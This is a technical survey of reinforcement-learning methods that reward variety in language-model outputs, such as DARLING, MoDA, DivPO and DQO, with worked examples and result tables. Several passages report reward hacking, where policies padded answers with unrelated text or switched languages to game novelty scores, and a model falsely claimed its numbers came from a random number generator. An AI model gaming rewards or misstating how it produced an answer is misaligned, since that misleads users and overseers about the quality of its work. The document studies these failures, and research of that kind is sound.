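If answers aren't grouped, the plain reply earns the least and the replies with added reasons earn more. When an answer can join a group by matching any one member, a few in-between answers can merge responses that have little in common. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) groups claims this way, then uses a second algorithm to break up the larger groups.

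The threshold for sameness matters as much as the rule. For example, four responses might sit at 0, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.40 on a line, with any two linked if they are closer than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, all four are separate and receive full credit. At 0.10, the first three form a chain and receive 1/3 each, even though the ends of the chain are 0.16 apart. At 0.25, all four merge and none receives credit. In McCabe and colleagues' comparison, raising the embedding threshold from 0.05 to 0.15 reduced agreement with the human grouping from 82% to 66% of pairs on questions with several kinds of answer.

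In a sample of n responses, a response whose answer appears m times receives a credit of (n − m)/(n − 1). With eight samples, a unique answer gets 1, an answer that appears four times gets 0.57, and one that appears eight times gets 0. If the policy gives an answer a quarter of the time, that answer's average credit is 0.75 for any n, but small samples make the credit noisier. A response with this answer is the only one in its sample 42% of the time with four samples and 13% of the time with eight. In MoDA, by contrast, adding a response to the sample can only lower the nearest-neighbor distances of the others or leave them unchanged, so the same bonus weight has less effect in larger samples.

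Small samples also miss rare answers. McCabe and colleagues correct for this with a formula from ecologists who estimate how many species a survey missed. If k kinds appear among n samples and f of those kinds appear only once, the estimated total is kn/(n − f). For example, if ten samples contain five kinds and three of those kinds appear once, the estimate is about seven kinds. The formula fails when every sample is unique, because it divides by zero.

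### The effect on a trained model

Li and colleagues tested how much the definition of "same" matters by training Llama-3.1-8B with the same reward but two different ways of deciding whether answers match. They ran each version with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The quality columns are for the runs without division.

| Sameness test in the reward | Distinct, with division | Distinct, without division | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing win rate |
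|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.08 | 2.28 | 52.6% | 68.1% |
| 4-grams | 2.79 | 3.59 | 53.8% | 71.9% |
| Classifier | 3.35 | 5.49 | 55.2% | 68.8% |

Judged quality was similar with both tests, since each was ahead on one benchmark and the creative-writing scores have margins of about three to four points. But the classifier led to 5.49 different answers out of ten, compared with 3.59 for 4-grams. The 4-gram reward didn't produce more varied wording either, as 95.6% of 4-grams were distinct with that reward and 96.0% with the classifier. The classifier's advantage fell from 1.90 answers to 0.56 when training kept the division, so the benefit of a better test depends on the rest of the training recipe.

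In mathematics, the policy exploited the n-gram reward by switching languages or adding commentary after the final answer, including remarks on what it had learned and a prediction of the problem's difficulty. Such text contains many new 4-grams but no new solution. Averaged over four competition benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 22.5% pass@1 and 54.5% pass@128 with the 4-gram reward, 23.4% and 53.4% with ordinary GRPO, and 26.9% and 61.0% with the math classifier.

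Models can exploit embedding distance in similar ways. MoDA penalizes excessive length, answers in the wrong language and formatting errors, and gives diversity credit only to responses that pass a quality check.

### Training and testing with the same notion of sameness

The classifier's advantage, 5.49 against 3.59, is partly due to how the comparison was set up. Li and colleagues trained the policy with a classifier that had learned from NoveltyBench's human labels, then evaluated it with NoveltyBench's original classifier, which had learned from the same labels. The two classifiers use different networks, so they won't share every error, but they do share a definition of sameness and any quirks in the labels. The model trained on 4-grams was evaluated on a different measure from the one used in its training.

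A test can also become less accurate once a policy trains against it. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels 20% of paraphrases as different, and some style of writing raises that rate to 60%. That style would triple the credit for repeating one idea, so training would favor it. The published accuracies don't measure this effect, because they come from responses that various models wrote before any policy had trained against the classifier.

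An example from Li and colleagues shows where this could happen. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and adds that there is no need to explain. Before training, Llama-3.3-70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it named three different shops across four answers, which is an improvement, but it gave detailed reasons each time. Two of the answers recommended Bellroy for different reasons, and Li and colleagues describe these as meaningfully distinct. If the classifier also labels them as distinct, the policy can be rewarded for changing its explanation while repeating its recommendation.

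MoDA's training reward and one of its main diversity scores overlap in a similar way, because both use distances between sentence embeddings. *Forty Shades of Blue* also reports a learned pairwise test and a count that needs no embeddings. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the trained model gave 40 different shades, 122% more than before training. Pass@k in mathematics also does not depend on the sameness test.

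Comparing several measures helps, but they can disagree for reasons other than noise. *One Model, Many Modes* scored novelty as a response's difference from ten ordinary samples from the same model for the same prompt. The embedding and judge scores had a correlation of 0.91 when averaged over many prompts. For ten responses to the same prompt, the correlations between the judge, embedding and n-gram scores were only 0.32 to 0.38, although each measure gave nearly the same averages on different halves of the prompts. A novelty reward has to rank responses to the same prompt, which is where the measures agree least. Having people label pairs of responses from the trained policy would be the most direct check.

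## Crediting an answer for being different from other samples

Novelty credit is extra reward for an answer that differs from the other samples. On its own, it would favor gibberish, so every design also has to account for quality.

DARLING, the method from Li and colleagues, multiplies the two:

reward = quality × share of the other samples that differ

Quality here is a reward model's score. Suppose a policy writes four jokes with quality scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The first two are the same joke in different words, so each differs from two of the other three samples, a share of 2/3.

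| Joke | Quality | Share that differ | Reward | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.125 | −0.025 |
| Second (same joke) | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.125 | −0.025 |
| Third | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.025 | +0.175 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.275 | −0.125 |

DARLING omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the advantages are rewards minus the group mean. Rewarding quality alone mostly reinforces the joke that the policy sampled twice, while rewarding the product of quality and diversity reinforces the third joke and slightly discourages the repeated one. The fourth joke is as different from the rest as the third is, but its low quality still gives it a negative advantage.

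### How the credit balances the answers

If a policy gives an answer with probability p, then on average a fraction 1 − p of the other samples differ from it. The answer's average reward is quality × (1 − p), which falls as the answer becomes more common. Ignoring the KL penalty, two answers are in balance when their average rewards are equal. If their qualities are 0.9 and 0.8, they balance at probabilities of 53% and 47%. Under an ordinary reward with β = 0.001, the value Li and colleagues used, the better answer would get almost all of the probability.

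Novelty credit also reduces the reference policy's bias toward some answers over equally good ones, whereas ordinary rewards preserve that bias. If two jokes both have a quality of 1 and start with probabilities of 90% and 10%, DARLING's reward moves the optimum to 59% and 41% at β = 0.1, and to nearly even at β = 0.001.

The same pressure can preserve weak answers. Alongside the answers with qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, one with a quality of 0.5 would settle at 8% of samples, while one with a quality of 0.4 would disappear. Weak answers are harder to preserve when there are more good ones. If twenty answers have a quality of 1 and each appears 5% of the time, each earns 0.95, so any answer with a quality below 0.95 disappears.

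A question with one right answer has the opposite problem. If the right answer has a quality of 1 and a wrong one has 0.2, the policy settles at 83% right answers and 17% wrong ones, because always giving the right answer earns no credit. The product therefore suits factual questions only if wrong answers score close to zero.

### Negative scores

Multiplication also assumes that quality is positive, but Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point. Adding a constant to them, which makes no difference to ordinary training, changes DARLING's rewards:

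| Constant added to every quality score | First and second jokes | Third joke | Fourth joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| +10 | 7.27 | 10.80 | 10.50 |

When scores are negative, repeating an answer raises its reward, because a smaller share of differing samples brings the reward closer to zero. A group of identical answers would earn zero, which is more than a negatively scored answer would earn if it differed from any other sample. When scores are large and positive, novelty affects the reward more than quality does, so the weak fourth joke earns more than the repeated good one.

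Li and colleagues don't specify how the method handles negative scores. One remedy is to subtract the group's lowest score from each score first. The four rewards would then be 0.27, 0.27, 0.30 and 0, regardless of any constant the reward model adds to its scores.

### Adding, multiplying and gating

A sum of quality and weighted novelty credit has no trouble with negative scores, but the result depends on the weight. A quality gate is a third option, in which only responses above a quality threshold receive novelty credit. Here are the rewards with a weight of 3 on novelty and a threshold of 0.6:

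| Joke | Product | Sum | Gated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second (quality 0.9) | 0.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Third (quality 0.8) | 0.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Fourth (quality 0.5) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Gibberish in place of the fourth (quality 0) | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

With the plain sum, gibberish gets a higher reward than a good joke that appears twice. The product and the gate both prevent this, but the gate makes the reward jump at the quality threshold. Raising the fourth joke's quality from 0.59 to 0.61 would increase its reward from 0.59 to 3.61, so small errors in the reward model matter a lot near the threshold and very little elsewhere.

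A sum can work when its parts are on similar scales. Li and colleagues standardized quality and novelty before adding them, then compared this sum with the product of the two. The sum gave 5.23 different answers out of ten and an AlpacaEval win rate of 53.2%, while the product gave 5.49 and 55.2%. On creative writing, the two methods differed by less than half a point. Li and colleagues chose the product mainly because it needs no weight.

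*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), or DivPO, uses a gate to choose training examples. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method, which skips the reward model and trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. DPO pairs usually contrast the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. In DivPO, the chosen response is the most unusual one above a quality threshold, whatever its exact score, and the rejected response is the least unusual one below it. For the four jokes and a threshold of 0.6, DivPO would choose the third joke over the fourth, whereas ordinary DPO would choose one of the two copies.

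### DARLING's results

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on chat prompts to compare DARLING with GRPO, DivPO and the unlikeliness reward from *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025). That paper found that GRPO rarely reinforces correct solutions that are unlikely under the policy, and it attributes this to the optimizer rather than GRPO's formula. The unlikeliness reward counteracts this bias by giving less reward to solutions that are already likely.

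| Model and training | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing win rate | EQ-Bench Elo | Distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 639 | 4.34 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 45.6% | 59.5% | 724 | 3.53 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, before training | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
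| GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 69.5% | 84.2% | 1346 | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1531 | 4.26 |

DARLING recovered all the variety that GRPO had removed, and the 70B model's outputs ended up more varied than before training. On the 8B model, DivPO recovered about 70% of the lost variety and the unlikeliness reward about 45%, but both had lower win rates than GRPO.

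The unlikeliness reward takes little compute because it doesn't require a test for sameness, but an improbable text isn't necessarily a new idea. Suppose a policy produces one idea 50% of the time, in 1,000 equally likely wordings, and another idea 1% of the time, always in the same words. Each wording of the first idea has a probability of 0.05%, so the rarer idea would look 20 times as common.

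Part of DARLING's gain in quality comes from dropping the division by the standard deviation. GRPO without the division reached 52.6% on AlpacaEval, which accounts for 3.8 points of the 6.4-point difference between GRPO and DARLING. Novelty credit adds the other 2.6. For creative writing, either change alone produces roughly the whole gain. Dropping the division raised GRPO's win rate from 61.1% to 68.1%, and novelty credit then added only 0.7 points. With the division kept, novelty credit raised the win rate from 61.1% to 69.7%.

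Neither change alone raised Distinct above 3.35, DARLING's score with the division kept, so the gain in variety needed both. The unlikeliness baseline scored 3.53. If it also kept the division, as the main GRPO baseline did, it is fairer to compare that score with 3.35. DARLING's advantage over it in variety would then come from how training scales the rewards, although DARLING with the division still had the higher AlpacaEval win rate, at 51.6%.

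The mathematics results fit Li and colleagues' explanation that the division amplifies noise in fine-grained scores. Scores in mathematics are either 1 or 0, and removing the division barely changed GRPO's average pass@1 (23.4% with it and 23.5% without).

When solutions are scored 1 or 0, DARLING's product gives a wrong solution no reward, however unusual it is. On four mathematics competitions, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING averaged 70.2% pass@128, compared with 60.0% when trained with GRPO. The paper's text gives a gain of 1.9 points in pass@1, but its scores for the individual competitions imply 3.9 points.

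The chat results come with a few caveats. On difficult math and coding prompts, the 8B model's win rate was 31.1% with DARLING and 33.9% with GRPO, a gap about the size of the margins of error. EQ-Bench measures originality along with other aspects of quality, and against models with similar ratings, the DARLING model did best on originality and avoiding clichés. When a user asked the 70B model to pick a number between 1 and 100, its four answers changed from 53 every time to 53, 73, 67 and 53, but three of the new answers falsely attributed the number to a cryptographic random number generator.

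### MoDA's gate, distances and roles

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, sets a separate quality gate for each prompt. Before training, the original model writes five responses to the prompt and a reward model scores them. The threshold is then

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − mean score)

With α = 0.5, scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 give a threshold of 3.5, which four of the five responses pass. Scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 give a threshold of 6, which only one passes, so a single lucky response can make the gate much stricter. But adding a constant to all the scores moves the threshold by the same amount, so the gate, unlike DARLING's product, doesn't depend on where the scores' zero point is.

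The full reward is

reward = quality term + 100 × gate × distance to the nearest other response + penalties

The gate is 1 for responses at or above the threshold and 0 for the rest. The distance ranges from 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction to 1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions. The quality term levels off for responses far above or below the threshold. The penalties are for length, language and formatting.

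If the quality term ranges from −1 to 1, quality above the threshold can add at most one point, the same as an extra 0.01 of distance, so training mostly rewards distance once an answer passes the threshold.

When novelty is measured by the distance to the nearest other response, a single duplicate reduces that distance to zero and removes all novelty credit. If six responses consist of three pairs of identical answers, none of them gets any. DARLING would give each response 80% of the full credit, because each differs from four of the other five.

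MoDA also helps the policy coordinate its six responses to a prompt by generating each with a different instruction, such as "You are role 1" or "You are role 2". The roles have no descriptions, so the model must learn during training how to use them. If a policy picks evenly among six answers, six independent draws give only about four different ones on average, while six roles give all six if each settles on a different answer. Without a role instruction, the model gives ordinary single answers, which is useful for factual questions.

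### What each part of MoDA contributes

*Forty Shades of Blue* tests the parts separately on Qwen3-8B. In the table, accuracy is the average over seven general benchmarks, including grade-school math, multiple-choice knowledge questions and instruction following. Distance is the average embedding distance between ten answers to the same open-ended chat prompt.

| Version | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Distance |
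|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, no training | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality reward only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Distance reward only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Ungated sum, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Ungated sum, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| One role for all responses | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.239 |
| Six written personas | 70.1% | 66.1% | 0.194 |
| Full MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

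The gate makes the largest difference. With it, the model's accuracy when playing a role stays above 70% even at a distance weight of 100, while a weight of 10 destroys that accuracy without the gate. Distances near 1 are also a warning sign, since the two versions that reached them could hardly answer benchmark questions while playing a role.

In mode-conditioned diversity alignment, the roles contribute less than the name suggests. Training with a single role achieved 86% of the full method's gain in distance over the untrained model, which scored 0.132. Written personas such as "a skeptical analyst" did worse as roles than plain numbers.

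The full method's distance is 0.257 in these comparisons but 0.482 in the main results, and the discrepancy is unexplained. Its accuracy is 73.2% in both. The ablation models were trained for two passes through the data and the main model for four. That may explain the different distances, but it would make the identical accuracy surprising.

### DARLING on another model, and MoDA's own costs

*Forty Shades of Blue* also retrained DARLING and DivPO on Qwen3-8B. It trained DARLING once on the same mixture of instructions and open-ended prompts as MoDA, and once on chat prompts from WildChat, the dataset Li and colleagues used. In some runs, the model could reason in a hidden trace before answering ("thinking").

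| Model | Distance, chat prompts | NoveltyBench utility | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 0.132 | 4.58 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, mixed data | 0.203 | 5.24 | 57.9% |
| DARLING, WildChat | 0.185 | 4.00 | 62.7% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 4.87 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 5.47 | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.136 | 4.90 | 75.8% |
| DivPO, thinking | 0.200 | 5.06 | 71.7% |
| MoDA, thinking | 0.909 | 3.39 | 76.8% |

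DARLING looks much weaker here than in Li and colleagues' tests. On the mixed data, its average accuracy fell five points, and its accuracy on grade-school math fell from 84.5% to 63.5%. On WildChat, average accuracy barely changed, but utility, which combines quality and variety, fell from 4.58 to 4.00. DARLING increased the distance between answers on both datasets, but less than DivPO did.

The two papers' results don't directly contradict each other, because Li and colleagues trained Llama models for chat and measured win rates, not accuracy on these benchmarks. The comparison on Qwen3-8B also favors MoDA, because MoDA trains on embedding distance and DARLING on a classifier's judgments. With five attempts per question instead of one, both DARLING models beat the original, scoring 84.4% and 83.5% against 81.8%. They could often still produce a correct answer, but a user who asked once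 was less likely to get one. Giving less credit to a repeated right answer could produce this pattern, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

MoDA can also lower answer quality. With thinking enabled, its NoveltyBench utility fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Utility rises with variety if quality stays the same, so a 31% fall despite much greater variety means that individual answers scored far lower. With GLM-4-9B, another open model, utility fell from 4.14 to 2.70. The researchers blame a reward model that favors long answers, which led the policy to add needless introductions. Removing these raised the score to about 3.3, still below the original. With Llama-3.1-8B, utility rose from 4.80 to 6.17.

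For its chat prompts, a dataset called Infinite-Chat, *Forty Shades of Blue* reports accuracy on general benchmarks as "quality" and doesn't score the quality of the chat answers themselves. That accuracy comes from the model without roles, while the variety comes from the model with roles, so it can't show whether the varied chat answers were good. About five-sixths of the ten-point gain in accuracy comes from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, while accuracy on general knowledge and instruction following fell slightly.

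Some of the paper's examples show what kinds of answers pass the gate. When a user asked for a random reply to the chess opening 1. b3, the original model suggested d5 every time. The roles suggested several replies, but one was a second move for White when it was Black's turn. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times, while the roles named six different books. Those included *The Night Fire* and *The Night Tiger*, which don't often appear on such lists.

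### Weighting rare human stories

Credit for novelty can also be computed from human writing instead of the policy's own samples. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used stories from a Reddit forum where many people respond to the same prompt and readers vote on the stories. They trained with DPO on pairs of stories, treating the one with more votes as the winner, and multiplied each pair's loss by the winner's deviation, which is its average embedding distance from the other stories for that prompt.

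The method rescales the deviations so that the lowest is 0 and the average is 1. For example, deviations of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 could become weights of 0, 0.5 and 2.5. The most typical story then has no influence as a winner, while the most unusual one counts two and a half times as much as in ordinary DPO. Unlike DARLING's credit, these weights stay fixed during training, so a kind of story that is rare in the data keeps its high weight even after the policy starts writing it often.

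Five of the researchers compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the share of comparisons that an 8B Llama model with deviation weights won and lost. The rest were undecided.

| Comparison | Best single story | More varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation-weighted DPO against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Deviation-weighted DPO against ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

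The comparison with ordinary DPO is the better test of the weights, since both models learned from the same human stories. Their outputs showed a statistically significant difference in variety but not in quality. However, the judges' agreement on which model was more varied was close to chance, with a score of 0.12.

Chung and colleagues also compared their method with DivPO on the same data. Deviation weights produced more variety, while DivPO often scored slightly higher on quality, probably because it selects the best winners and the worst losers. With at most four stories per prompt, deviation weights lowered quality because a larger share of winning stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality to the level of ordinary DPO but reduced variety somewhat.

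### Distance from the center of the group

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents PPR-GDE, a method that adds novelty credit to a reward based on direct comparisons. It splits the samples for a prompt into pairs, and a language model judges each pair twice, once in each order. A response that wins both times gets a positive reward, which is smaller for longer responses, and the loser gets a negative one. If the two verdicts conflict, neither response counts in the update.

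The novelty credit is the distance between a response's embedding and the average embedding of its group, rescaled so that the closest response gets 0 and the farthest gets 1. This can miss obvious variety and give full credit to duplicates. Suppose the embeddings are points on a line. If two responses are at 0 and two are at 1, all four are equally far from the average of 0.5, so none earns credit. If three are at 0 and two are at 1, the two at 1 both earn full credit even though they are identical.

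The experiments trained small models to play characters. The number of clusters, a count of groups of similar answers, changed as follows:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | PPR-GDE | Share of GRPO's loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.28 | 1.98 | 2.27 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.08 | 2.39 | 3.02 | 37% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.53 | 1.39 | 2.04 | 30% |

For the 3B model, removing the novelty credit from PPR-GDE lowered the count from 2.27 to 1.84. It also raised the score for general response quality from 2.60 to 2.81, while the score for staying in character hardly changed. Keeping the credit but replacing the comparisons with ordinary scores raised the count to 7.67 and lowered the character score from 4.99 to 4.22. As in MoDA's tests, novelty in an ungated sum can outweigh quality when the two parts are out of balance.

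### Getting varied samples to reward

The online methods can reinforce an unusual answer only if the policy produces it during training. If an answer has a probability of 0.1%, a group of eight samples contains it less than 1% of the time. Two methods for creative writing therefore try to make the samples more varied.

In *DPWriter*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the model plan a text in explicit steps before writing it. Their method branches into different plans at this stage, then rewards responses for differing from the others in their group. Two stories that start from different plans are more likely to differ in plot than two written from the same plan. The researchers report more variety on creative-writing benchmarks with no loss of quality.

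*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) presents DivLM, a method that continues the base model's pretraining on creative texts chosen for their range of styles and narratives before applying reinforcement learning. This gives the model more kinds of story to draw on before any reward favors some over others.

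## Scoring a set of answers as a whole

A set-level reward gives several answers one joint score, such as the number of good, different jokes in a group of four, whereas novelty credit adjusts each answer's own reward by comparing it with the other samples. A joint score fits how people use varied answers, since someone who asks for four jokes cares about the collection. But training changes the probability of individual answers, so every set-level method needs a way to divide the score among them.

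### Leaving an answer out

The usual way to divide it is leave-one-out credit:

credit for an answer = score of the full set − score of the set without that answer

One way to score a set of jokes is to multiply their average quality by the number of distinct jokes divided by the total number. The four jokes have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the first two are versions of the same joke. The full set therefore scores 0.775 × 3/4, or about 0.58.

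| Joke left out | Average quality of the rest | Share that are different | Score of the rest | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First or second | 0.73 | 3/3 | 0.73 | −0.15 |
| Third | 0.77 | 2/3 | 0.51 | +0.07 |
| Fourth | 0.87 | 2/3 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

Removing either copy would improve the set, so each copy gets negative credit despite its high quality. The weak fourth joke raises the set's variety as much as it lowers the set's quality.

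The policy draws its samples independently, so the score of the remaining answers doesn't depend on the one left out. Subtracting that score reduces the noise in training without changing the average direction of the update.

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, also multiply a set's average reward by its variety, but they give every answer in the set the same credit, which is the set's score minus the average score of several sets. They do this so that training also reinforces attempts that add variety but don't yet succeed. Averaged over many samples, however, this rule and the earlier one push the policy in the same direction, because they differ only in what they subtract.

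The tests used toy problems. In five grid worlds, where an agent follows instructions such as going to a red ball, the method had a higher success rate than the best of four standard methods in three and came within a point of it in the other two. In a puzzle about finding triangles in a graph, the method found more distinct triangles than PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, but slightly fewer of its answers were valid.

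### Measuring variety as a volume

DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), the method from Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, scores variety with a determinant. It scales each answer's embedding vector to length 1, and a table L holds the cosine of the angle between every pair. The determinant of L is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the vectors. For two answers with cosine c, the box is a parallelogram, and

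det(L) = 1 × 1 − c × c = 1 − c²

Two unrelated answers (cosine 0) score 1, two with a cosine of 0.5 score 0.75, two with a cosine of 0.9 score 0.19, and two identical answers score 0.

The training objective uses the logarithm of the determinant, which falls without limit as two answers become alike. At a cosine of 0.99 it is already −3.9. One accidental repeat could outweigh every other part of the reward. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding the identity matrix I to L, which raises each diagonal entry by 1. For two answers, the determinant becomes 4 − c², and its logarithm stays between 1.10 and 1.39.

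The table compares the determinant with average distance, measured as 1 minus the cosine, for four answers.

| Four answers | Average distance | det(L) | log det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Two pairs of copies, pointing in opposite directions | 1.33 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Two pairs of copies, at right angles | 0.67 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Four answers, all at right angles | 1 | 1 | 2.77 |

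Average distance ranks the two opposed pairs above four unrelated answers, because the long distances between the pairs outweigh the zero distances within them. The determinant is zero for the opposed pairs, because their vectors all lie on one line and enclose no volume. It is also zero for any set with an exact repeat, however varied the other answers are. Adding the identity matrix therefore also lets the score distinguish partly varied sets from four copies of one answer.

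Each answer's credit is then its own reward plus a leave-one-out term:

reward + α × log[det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)]

Here L₋ᵢ is the table without answer i, and α is the weight on diversity. If two of three answers are copies and the third is unrelated, the term is 0.41 for each copy and 0.69 for the third.

Chen and colleagues prove that the term lies between 0 and log(1 + k) for k samples, but its actual range is narrower. Because every vector has length 1, the term never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, for any k. With four samples it never falls below 0.22, its value when all four are copies. At α = 1, novelty can therefore make up for a difference in reward of at most 0.47. This is still a large difference, because DQO first scales the rewards so that the largest is roughly 1.

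Determinants also define a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that comes from quantum physics and random matrix theory. Each set's probability is proportional to its determinant, so sets of similar items are rare. When α equals β, the ideal distribution for DQO's objective without the identity matrix has this form, with each answer's vector scaled according to its reward and reference probability. Higher rewards lengthen the vectors, and greater differences between answers widen the angles between them. Both increase the volume the vectors span. At α = 1, with equal reference probabilities, a pair of answers with a cosine of 0.9 is as likely as an unrelated pair only if its combined reward is 1.66 higher.

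A policy that draws its answers independently can only approximate this ideal, because it can't avoid an answer it has already given in another sample.

### DQO's gains and its exploit

In the city-recommendation test, Chen and colleagues sampled each trained model 100 times. After GRPO, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. With average distance as the diversity score, 85 of the 100 recommendations were New Orleans or Asheville, and the rest were split between two other cities. With the determinant as the score, the model recommended eleven cities, most often Budapest (45 times). If different cities are treated as completely dissimilar, the three models' Vendi scores are 1.1, 3.0 and 4.6, respectively.

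The results are more modest on ordinary instructions, such as those in Dolly. The next table shows the Dolly results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The unlikeliness reward in the table is the method from *Rewarding the Unlikely*.

| Training | Reward, one answer | Reward, best of ten | Distinct 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.65 | 8.39 | 0.64 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 5.86 | 8.50 | 0.70 |
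| DQO, α = 1 | 5.92 | 8.74 | 0.69 |
| DQO, α = 1.5 | 5.47 | 8.56 | 0.79 |
| DQO, α = 2 | 5.42 | 8.69 | 0.82 |

At α = 1, DQO improves both reward and variety over PPO, but the unlikeliness reward does almost as well without any embeddings. At α = 2, DQO's wording becomes much more varied, but its reward for a single answer falls below PPO's. With two samples per prompt instead of four, DQO's share of distinct 4-grams is 0.62, slightly lower than PPO's.

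The size of the quality loss is uncertain, because the paper's later comparisons list different rewards for the same settings (6.56 at α = 1 and 6.41 at α = 2) but the same best-of-ten scores. With those rewards, even α = 2 would beat PPO. The rewards also come from the reward model used in training.

The later comparisons do show the identity matrix's effect. Halving its weight raised the share of distinct 4-grams from 0.69 to 0.83 and the reward from 6.56 to 6.72. Cutting it to a tenth raised the share to 0.96 but lowered the reward to 3.44.

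Distinct 4-grams measure wording, and Chen and colleagues did not report NoveltyBench's Distinct metric. They did ask people to compare the variety of sets of four answers from the ordinary model and DQO, using 18 prompts from their four tasks. On a scale from 0 (the ordinary model's set is more varied) to 1 (DQO's set is more varied), the average was 0.66, and no prompt scored below 0.5.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, DQO raised pass@10 from 87.9% to 91.2%, while pass@1 fell from 76.8% to 76.3%. These runs used a reward model to score the whole solution, because a simpler reward for a correct final answer had led the model to solve the problem and then pad its response with unrelated text. After correctly counting a girl's gold and silver coins, for example, it started on a multiple-choice question about powers of five. The padding made the embeddings differ without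 risking the reward for the right answer.

Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the diversity term by the response's similarity to the prompt. The model then padded its responses with related material. For example, after answering a question about a man's lunch breaks, it added a made-up problem about walking his dog.

### Why the best of n isn't enough

A set can also be given the reward of its best member. This best-of-n objective resembles someone reading several drafts and keeping one, and pass@k is the version for answers that are either right or wrong. Best-of-n scoring seems to encourage variety, since a failed experiment doesn't lower the set's reward if another sample succeeds.

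With a single reward function, however, a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer already gets the highest possible score. Suppose one joke has a reward of 1.0 and another 0.9, and the policy tells the better one with probability p. The best of two samples then averages

1 − 0.1 × (1 − p)²

At p = 0.7, the expected best-of-two reward is 0.991, compared with 0.97 for the average reward of one sample. The best-of-two objective therefore favors the better joke less strongly, which lets a given KL penalty preserve more variety, but it is still highest at p = 1. If the two jokes have equal rewards, every mixture scores the same, so nothing restores the balance if chance moves the policy toward one of them.

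*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) avoids this by having the model write K answers in one response and rewarding the number of correct ones. A format reward discourages repeats. If a question has one correct answer, the objective is the same as pass@K, and if it has several, the model gets more reward for including more of them. A policy that writes the same list every time can still be optimal, but the list contains different answers.

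### Sets that satisfy several reward functions

ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), which *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* presented in June 2026, keeps the best-of-n idea but replaces the single reward function with a distribution over reward functions. For each function it finds the best answer in the set, then averages the results:

set score = average over R of max(R(y₁), …, R(yₙ))

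Suppose half of users like only dry jokes and half like only silly ones. One reward function gives 1 to the dry joke and 0 to the silly one, and the other does the reverse. The policy draws two jokes, each dry with probability p. A fan of dry jokes gets one with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and a fan of silly jokes with probability 1 − p². The average is

½ + p(1 − p)

The set's expected score is 0.5 if the policy always tells the same kind of joke, 0.59 if it tells one kind with probability p = 0.9, and 0.75, the maximum, at p = 0.5. The average reward of a single joke is 0.5 for every p, so ordinary training does not reward keeping both kinds.

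Leave-one-out credit also pushes the model toward a balance of dry and silly jokes. If both samples are dry, removing either one leaves the set's score unchanged, so each earns zero. If one is dry and one is silly, each is the only joke that satisfies its function, so each earns 0.5. A rare kind of joke is more often the only one of its kind in the set, so it earns more credit on average.

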